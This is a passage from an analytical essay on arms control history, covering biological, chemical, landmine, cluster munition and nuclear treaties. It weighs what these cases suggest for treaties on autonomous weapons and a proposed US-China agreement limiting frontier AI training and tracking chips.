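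Ken Alibek, a senior manager at Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons agency, later said he had believed the Americans were cheating too, until he visited their former weapons sites in 1991 and found them inactive. If his colleagues believed the same, inspections might have removed one reason for the Soviet programme. But Moscow did not want inspectors on Soviet territory, and the programme was far larger than a precaution against American cheating required. Trager argues that the Biological Weapons Convention still made a difference, because governments can't admit to having these weapons and scientists can't admit to working on them.

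### Chemical weapons: equal duties and inspectors

Chemical weapons were harder to give up because they are more useful. Scharre and Lamberth note that even the threat of gas forces soldiers to fight in masks, which make it harder to breathe, see and shoot. The American government at first wanted exceptions for itself in any ban. It wanted to keep 2 per cent of its stocks until every country capable of making chemical weapons had joined, and to keep the right to answer a gas attack with gas. President George H. W. Bush dropped both demands in May 1991, which helped negotiators finish the treaty the next year.

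Eight countries declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents under the Chemical Weapons Convention, including about 40,000 in Russia and 28,000 in the United States. Russia finished destroying its stockpile in 2017. The United States finished in July 2023, eleven years after the treaty's final deadline, having spent tens of billions of dollars. Inspectors watched the work and confirmed the totals. No other treaty has made the strongest states destroy so much under a rule that bound all its members.

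Inspectors are much better at checking what a country declares than at finding what it hides. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons in 2013 but kept some back. In 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in the English city of Salisbury with a nerve agent that Russia had developed and never declared. Britain charged Russian intelligence officers over the attack, and Russia denied involvement.

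Punishing a violator is harder still when a great power protects it. In 2017 Russia vetoed an extension of the inquiry that was identifying who had used gas in Syria. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention then voted, by 82 to 24, to let their own inspectors name the culprits. Russia opposed this too, but it had no veto there. Baruch had wanted roughly the same veto-free arrangement for atomic energy, but with a power to punish that the inspectors lacked.

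### South Africa: a threat that went away

South Africa gave up its bombs in secret. F. W. de Klerk ordered them destroyed soon after he became president in 1989, and engineers melted down the uranium before the country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. De Klerk did not tell the public until March 1993. Inspectors compared the factory records with the remaining uranium and found them consistent.

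South Africa gave up its nuclear bombs when the threat to the country had receded and de Klerk wanted to end its isolation. Some critics suspect that the white government also did not want to leave the bombs to Nelson Mandela's party, which was likely to win the first free election. Public pressure played little part, since the public did not know the bombs existed. South Africa kept its bomb-grade uranium, under inspection, and remained by far the strongest military power in its region.

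Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads left on its territory in the 1990s in return for promises from Russia, the United States and Britain to respect its borders. Russia broke its promise in 2014. South Africa has faced no comparable threat since it disarmed.

### Which conditions recur?

Several conditions come up repeatedly in these cases, but each has at least one exception.

Scharre and Lamberth consider a weapon's military value the most important influence on whether states want to limit it. The biological treaty fits this view well, but the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles does not. American missiles in West Germany could have reached the Soviet Union in minutes, and the Soviet Union had hundreds of new missiles aimed at Europe. Each side gave up valuable weapons because it cared more about removing the other's. Military value is also a matter of opinion, since Nixon's advisers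 and the Soviet generals reached opposite conclusions about biological weapons.

Parity makes an equal limit easier to accept because neither side has to give up a lead. Zaidi and Dafoe think the 1946 talks on controlling atomic energy might have had a better chance if the two powers had been equal in both atomic and conventional forces. In 1922 Britain, long the world's strongest naval power, accepted the same limit on battleships as the United States, 525,000 tons each. It could not afford to outbuild the Americans, so it gave up a lead it expected to lose anyway. Nixon's decision to renounce biological weapons in 1969 is an exception, since he did not wait for the Soviet Union to do the same. An equal treaty also may not last once the two sides are no longer equal. In 2002 the United States left a 1972 treaty that limited both sides' missile defences equally, when Russia was too weak to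 compete much in an arms race.

Inspection seems to explain much of the difference between the biological and chemical treaties. But states don't need inspectors when they can watch their rivals from a distance, as they could with battleships and missile silos. Inspection also doesn't guarantee compliance, as Iraq's secret work on a nuclear bomb showed.

**Domestic pressure** helped in 1969, and again in the 1980s, when large protests in Europe and America made governments keener on missile talks. It did not help in 1946, when many Americans supported international control but many also believed in an "atomic secret" that they had to keep from the Russians. Scientists failed to convince them that no single secret existed. That summer Congress passed a law that stopped the sharing of atomic knowledge even with Britain, which had helped build the bomb.

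The leading powers that gave up a whole class of weapons had other weapons to fall back on. The United States and Russia had nuclear weapons when they gave up germs and gas, and they still had thousands of other warheads after destroying their intermediate-range missiles. Britain did accept a lower rank at sea, so Trager goes slightly too far in concluding that "arms control does not happen when it limits the power of the powerful". But no state has yet given up the weapon its dominance mainly rested on while it still expected to keep its lead.

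### How far this applies to software and AI

The history is discouraging for a broad limit on advanced AI, because the United States and China both treat AI as a main source of their future power. It is more encouraging for narrow limits. Any soldier can understand a rule of "no gas", but Scharre and Lamberth compare "no AI" to a late nineteenth-century pledge not to industrialise. States did ban particular products of industry, such as exploding bullets. In 1995 they banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had made much use of them. That ban has lasted partly because it covers the weapon's purpose rather than technical details that might change.

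Rules that allowed a weapon in some circumstances and forbade it in others have a poor record in wartime. Limits on submarines and on bombing cities collapsed. If the Red Cross's proposal on autonomous weapons became law, its bans would therefore be more likely to survive a war than its restrictions on use.

Parity in AI may also reassure states less than nuclear parity did. Once a country can be sure of hitting back after a nuclear attack, extra warheads add little. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI would likewise add little, so two rivals that were level when they signed a treaty might still fear falling behind.

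Inspection is also harder for AI, because inspectors can watch a furnace burn nerve gas but can't confirm that a government has deleted its last copy of a program. Goldschmidt saw that some warheads could be hidden once there were thousands of them, but an AI model can be hidden as soon as one copy exists. Data centres are easier to find and count, so a limit on the computing power used to train AI might be easier to check. But an ordinary data centre can do both permitted and forbidden work, as a nuclear plant could in 1946. Oppenheimer's group proposed international ownership to solve that problem, and the companies that own today's data centres would strongly oppose it.

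There has also been no AI disaster comparable to Hiroshima, which made governments willing to discuss radical proposals for a year or so, though even then they adopted none.

For autonomous weapons, Trager suggests copying the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A few powerful states could keep the most advanced systems, such as large swarms, and would have a reason to stop others from getting them. States that went without them would receive guarantees of protection. The leading powers might well sign this, but it would fail the first test of a just law because it would not bind strong and weak alike. It might also be harder to enforce than the nuclear treaty, because drones are much easier to make than enriched uranium and their software is easy to copy. Other states have seen how the five nuclear powers treated their 1968 promise to pursue disarmament, so they would probably ask for a firm end date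 for the privilege.

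## Can a law work without the states that refuse it?

The Non-Proliferation Treaty brought in the strongest states by letting them keep their nuclear weapons. Since then, supporters of limits have instead written three bans that treat every member alike, and went ahead with each knowing that the main military powers would stay outside.

### How willing states got round the veto

In 1996 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the Geneva treaty under which states now discuss autonomous weapons, tried to agree on landmines. Because they needed consensus, they only tightened the rules on using mines. That October Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa by the end of 1997 to sign a complete ban. They negotiated it in Oslo under rules that let two thirds of the states outvote the rest. The United States asked for an exception for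 its mines in Korea and a long delay, and withdrew when the others refused. In December 1997, 122 states signed the ban.

Cluster munitions are bombs, shells and rockets that scatter small bomblets, many of which don't explode when they land and kill people years later. In 2006 the Geneva parties could not agree to negotiate a treaty on them, so Norway started separate talks. In May 2008, 107 states adopted a ban in Dublin. The ban exempted some advanced weapons with very few bomblets and let members fight alongside allies that still used cluster munitions. Those concessions made it easier for Britain, France and Germany to join.

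Supporters of the nuclear ban went through the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. In December 2016 the Assembly voted 113 to 35 to open negotiations. North Korea had voted for the talks in committee, weeks after testing a bomb, but stayed away from them, like the other eight nuclear-armed states. In July 2017 the conference adopted the treaty by 122 votes to 1, with the Netherlands against.

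The treaties banning landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons took effect once any 40, 30 and 50 states, respectively, had ratified them. The 1996 nuclear test ban can take effect only if 44 named states all ratify it. The United States, China and several others have not, so it has never come into force.

### What happened to the weapons

| | Landmines | Cluster munitions | Nuclear weapons |
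|---|---|---|---|
| Members in 2026 | 162 | About 110 | 75 |
| What members destroyed | More than 55 million mines | About 1.5 million munitions, holding some 179 million bomblets | Nothing, as none had any |
| Use by members | Ukraine, and a few other cases | None known | None |
| Main holders outside | Russia, Pakistan, India, China, United States | Russia, China, United States | All nine nuclear-armed states |
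| Use by non-members since | Russia, Myanmar, Iran, North Korea and others | Syria, Russia, Ukraine and others | None |

Landmines give the best evidence that a treaty can change the behaviour of states outside it, though this evidence is weaker than it first looks. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* reports that non-members held about 160 million mines in 1999 and may now hold fewer than 50 million. Russia alone still has about 26.5 million. But a revised figure for China could account for almost all of the apparent fall. The campaign once put China's stock at 110 million, and in 2014 China said it had fewer than five million. Nobody outside China knows how it counted.

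The change in production is clearer. Of the 51 states known to have made these mines, 36 were members of the treaty in 2025 and had stopped, including Britain, France and Italy, which was once a major exporter. Two of the 36, Finland and Poland, have since left the treaty. Human Rights Watch counts 15 non-members that make mines or keep the option to, up from 12 a year earlier. They include Poland, which now appears to be making them.

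Stigma seems to have influenced the holdouts most on exports. At least nine non-members, including China, India, Israel, Russia and the United States, formally stopped exporting mines. The campaign attributes this to its movement and the stigma the treaty created. The movement probably deserves more credit than the treaty, since the American moratorium dates from 1992, five years before states signed the treaty in Ottawa. The campaign found no conclusive case of one state supplying another with these mines from 1999 until late 2024, when Joe Biden sent some to Ukraine.

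Biden's decision to send anti-personnel mines to Ukraine is a fair test of what stigma can do. In 2022 he had promised not to use or export the mines except to defend Korea, largely restoring an Obama policy that Trump had cancelled in 2020. The United States had come close to obeying much of the Mine Ban Treaty, which it never joined, at a time when it had little use for the weapon. Then Ukraine, which was losing ground, asked for mines. At least 29 countries and the European Union voiced concern, but the decision stood. The National reports that the latest monitoring lists the United States as a "possible" recent user.

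Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, half of them in Myanmar and Syria, which have not joined the mine ban treaty. Myanmar's army has laid mines every year since monitoring began. Armed groups, which can't join the treaty, lay many more.

The treaty banning **cluster munitions** followed a similar course. By the end of 2023 its members had destroyed all the stocks they had declared. The United States has not joined, but the American company Textron stopped making the weapons in 2016, after the government suspended deliveries to Saudi Arabia over their use in Yemen. However, Russia has used them heavily in Ukraine. Ukraine has used them too, and the United States began supplying it with them in 2023. Lithuania left the treaty in 2025.

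The nuclear ban has not removed any warheads. The world total has fallen from about 15,000 in 2017 to about 12,000, but only because Russia and the United States were dismantling warheads they had already retired. The president of the General Assembly expects the total to grow, according to UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026).

The treaty's supporters point to other effects. During its first review conference, which ended on 4 December 2026, Melissa Parke of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons said that it had influenced the nuclear powers. WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* reported that Britain had just opened an inquiry into the veterans of its nuclear tests and France had widened compensation for test victims. The timing suggests that the treaty may have contributed, but veterans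 in both countries had been campaigning for decades. The treaty's members also agreed on a UN programme to match communities harmed by tests with offers of help. Unlike disarmament, that could do some good without any nuclear power's consent.

### Do such laws bind the wrong states?

Critics say that treaties of this kind disarm only governments that were never the danger. For nuclear weapons this is true so far, since the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons binds no state that has them.

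The landmine ban has partly worked without the states that refused it. In the 1990s dozens of ordinary armies and arms companies were supplying and laying mines, so a law that bound most governments covered much of the supply and use. In 2021 a representative of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots suggested that willing states could likewise agree first on autonomous weapons and then put pressure on the rest. Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* commented that this approach had largely worked with landmines. It did work for exports, and for production in many countries, but it has not stopped a non-member from using mines in a war it was afraid of losing.

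A law without the holdouts can therefore achieve a lot when the danger is spread among many states, but very little when it is concentrated in a few. It also puts members at a disadvantage if their enemy stays out, which is why five of Russia's neighbours have left the landmine ban.

Autonomous weapons fall somewhere between the two. They are "not like nuclear weapons in that they're inaccessible", Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute told KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026), since even criminal groups can buy or build some of them. A treaty with 120 members could cut off many suppliers, but a drone's software is much harder to monitor than mines. The landmine campaign has no inspectors and relies mostly on public reports, photographs and victims, whose injuries show that somebody laid a mine.

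### Four routes after Geneva

At the Geneva conference of November 2026, states agreed only to work for two more years on an instrument that may or may not be binding. Governments that want a treaty now have four main routes to one.

| Route | Who could stop it | Who favours it |
|---|---|---|
| The two-year Geneva mandate | Any of the convention's 128 parties | All accepted it, and Russia, India and Israel insist on this forum |
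| A conference under Article 8 of the convention | A majority of parties, by not agreeing to hold it, and perhaps any one state at the end | Campaigners, as a fallback |
| A process set up by the General Assembly | More than a third of the states voting | Some campaigners, and potentially many of the 163 states that called for negotiations |
| A separate treaty, as for landmines | Nobody, if enough states turn up | Campaigners since at least 2019, and some former military officers |

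The Geneva mandate is the only route that includes Russia and the United States, which is both its attraction and its weakness. Beatrice Fihn of Lex International called the agreement to extend talks "pushing the can down the road", according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, wanted governments to start work the following Monday. UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who had set 2026 as the deadline for a treaty, leaves office at the end of the year, so the treaty's supporters are losing their most prominent ally.

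Under Article 8 of the convention, any party can propose a new protocol, and if a majority of parties agree, the UN must call a conference open to all states. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) put that majority at 65 and counted 66 parties that had already said they were ready to negotiate on the experts' text. So there may be enough votes, though some of those 66 would probably hesitate to force a conference over Russian and American objections. The convention also says that states must adopt a new protocol in the same manner as the convention itself, which they adopted by consensus in 1980. So even if a majority opened the talks, a holdout could still claim a veto at the end.

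The General Assembly can set up negotiations by vote, as it did for nuclear weapons. The 163 votes for negotiations in October overstate support for holding them without the major powers, which Japan and South Korea want included.

A separate treaty would need a government to lead it, as Canada did for landmines and Norway did for cluster munitions. Swissinfo's *Killer robots* reported in 2019 that campaigners were already considering those two processes as models. Austria and Ireland are obvious candidates to lead. Austria held a large conference on autonomous weapons in 2024, and Ireland hosted the last round of the cluster munitions talks. The host could limit full participation to states that accept the aim of a ban, which would make the text stronger but leave the treaty with fewer members.

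Much would depend on whether France, Germany, Britain and South Korea joined, since they have arms industries and are allied with the United States. A clause letting members fight alongside allies that haven't joined, like the one in the cluster munitions ban, might persuade them, but it would also let members benefit in battle from weapons they had renounced.

Supporters may also have to choose between a strong law without the holdouts and a weak one with them. In 2011, the United States backed a protocol in Geneva that would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980, including large American stocks, but allowed many newer ones. About 50 states, many of them members of the 2008 treaty, refused because they thought it would make the newer weapons respectable, and the protocol failed for lack of consensus. Their refusal protected the stigma against cluster munitions but gave up a limit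 that some of the largest holders might have accepted.

### A pact led by Washington and Beijing

A treaty on the most advanced AI that only willing states joined would resemble the nuclear ban much more than the landmine ban. American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models, so a hundred other governments could promise not to build superintelligence without slowing its development.

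Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, therefore start with the two leaders, the United States and China. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that thinks building superintelligence with anything like present methods would likely cause human extinction. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but others did not, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

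Their draft agreement of November 2025 would work as follows:

- **Training.** It would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ calculations, or a trillion trillion. Runs above 10²² would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be free. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴, four times the ban's threshold.
- **Chips.** Governments would find existing AI chips and track new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Inspectors would check whether chips were running old models or training new ones.
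- **Research.** Members would ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes cheating easier to hide.
- **Enforcement.** Members would use export controls, sanctions and visa bans against states that refused, and would disrupt dangerous projects if necessary.
- **Control.** The United States and China would be the first members of an executive council, which could add states with "significant power or specific leverage over AI development".

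Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not exist. They also list drawbacks, including lost benefits from AI, secrets leaking through inspections, some risk of helping authoritarian governments, and the end of the American lead. The limits are also likely to become outdated, because better algorithms and data let developers get more from the same amount of computing.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers a hypothetical pact between the NATO countries and China to limit AI training, and looks for rules on when to relax or end it. A fixed expiry date would be easy to check, but companies would spend the last months preparing to race. A council of experts could judge the danger better, but governments might not accept its verdict. Finke recommends a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for continuing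 AI development safely. In extraordinary circumstances, a member could withdraw earlier on four months' notice, which is about the fastest anyone has built a leading data centre.

Four months' notice may make it too easy for a state to leave. A country with many chips running permitted models could switch those chips to training on the day its notice expired. The state with the most chips, currently the United States, would have the advantage, and China would know this when it signed.

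Finke also makes the deliberately pessimistic assumption that members could not shut down each other's computers, so they would obey mainly to protect their reputations. Downs and colleagues would expect such a treaty to fail, since the gain from cheating would be very large and the punishment small. Scher and colleagues respond to that problem with heavier inspection and sanctions, but if one of the two founders cheated, it is hard to see who besides the other would impose sanctions on it.

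### Would it be just?

The limits in the draft would be fairly equal, since American and Chinese companies would have to stop training large models along with everyone else. But existing models could apparently keep running, so companies that already had large models could go on selling them, while a company in Brazil or India could not train one to match. That would give the leaders a privilege rather like that of the five recognised nuclear powers.

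The draft does worse on consent. Two governments would settle the rules, and states that declined would face sanctions. Some states would sign for the security and access to computing it offers, but many would accept because they were weak, which fails Rawls's test of reciprocity. The draft does much better on verification, although it gives special weight to Washington's and Beijing's own findings.

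There is a serious case for a council of two, because if superintelligence might kill everyone, a state without a seat still gains its survival, and two members can change the limits faster than a conference of 193. But this doesn't justify limiting the council to two members permanently. The International Atomic Energy Agency has a 35-member board, with some seats for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology and others filled by election. An AI council could begin with two members and commit in its founding text to adding elected members by a fixed date. Member states without a seat could also have the right to vote on raising the limits and to see the inspectors' findings.

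### What smaller states can bargain with

Even a pact between the two leaders would need other countries' help to track the chips, which gives a few of them bargaining power. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of those chips, and two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, supply most of the special memory that AI chips need. Japan makes essential chemicals and equipment. These places probably have the "specific leverage" that would earn a council seat under the draft, though Beijing would object to a seat for Taiwan because of its status.

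The countries that supply advanced chips and chipmaking machines have so far mostly used this leverage on Washington's behalf. After American lobbying, the Netherlands has not let ASML sell its most advanced machines to China. It would struggle to block sales to the United States in the same way, because the machines contain American parts. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan also rely on American military protection. A threat to cut off American companies would be hard to believe, and it would not affect the chips those companies already own. It would be more realistic for the supplier countries to offer factory records for a chip register in return for a vote on how governments use it.

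Limiting access to markets can also put pressure on states that refuse a law, when enough buyers act together. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, restricted trade in the harmful chemicals with countries that stayed outside, so refusing to join became expensive. The landmine ban has no such penalty. The European Union could bar AI companies that refused inspection, but it would lose their products, and Donald Trump has threatened tariffs over European rules on American technology companies. Europe's position would be much stronger if Japan, India and Brazil made the same demand.

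Small states can also develop ways to verify compliance before the big ones agree to use them. In 1976, when a full ban on nuclear tests was still far off, Sweden persuaded other governments to set up a group of scientists to work out how to detect tests. Its work led to the network of more than 300 monitoring stations that now serves the 1996 test ban. The network has detected every nuclear test North Korea has announced, although the treaty is not in force. Countries with good computer scientists but no hope of leading in AI could similarly develop ways to check what a data centre is doing.

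### Too early or too late?

Rabitz (2025), in *A theory of international technology regulation*, argues that states tend to regulate a technology badly whether they act early or late. When it is new, nobody knows its risks, and a few states hold most of the capacity. Those states see mainly the benefits and the others see mainly the costs, so they can agree only on vague guidelines. Later the risks become clearer and the capacity spreads, so binding rules become possible. But by then companies, armies and existing rules have formed around the technology. Governments mostly turn the old guidelines into law without changing much of their content, which Rabitz calls lock-in.

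Synthetic biology, the redesign of living things, is an example of the early stage. A handful of industrial countries and China dominate the research, and the international rules are mainly non-binding guidance, such as that on genetically modified mosquitoes. Nuclear power is an example of the late stage. Governments had voluntary safety standards in the 1970s. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, they adopted two treaties within a year and several more in the 1990s. Rabitz thinks these treaties made the existing approach more binding but did not fundamentally change it.

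The argument depends on guessing what states would have agreed to without these obstacles, which nobody can observe. Chernobyl also suggests that a disaster can do more to produce rules than the slow spread of knowledge. The landmine ban doesn't fit the argument well either. By 1997 most of the world's armies had used mines for decades, which should have locked them into using these weapons, yet 122 governments signed a total ban within fourteen months of Canada's invitation. They could do so partly because mines were cheap and replaceable, and were visibly maiming farmers and children. Autonomous drones are becoming central to how armies fight, so lock-in is a more serious worry with drones than it was with mines.

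The spread of capacity may not help as much as Rabitz expects either. When only a few countries have autonomous weapons, the rest want limits. Once fifty have them, those fifty may agree more, but they may agree to keep the weapons. The two years until the Geneva group reports in 2028 therefore probably make a treaty less likely.

With AI, delay could also make a limit impossible to check. Scher and colleagues' plan works only while chips are expensive, few companies can make them, and training a powerful model takes thousands of them. They warn that all three conditions could change. Governments that can't yet agree on a limit could still start recording where the chips go, because tracing them later would be far harder.
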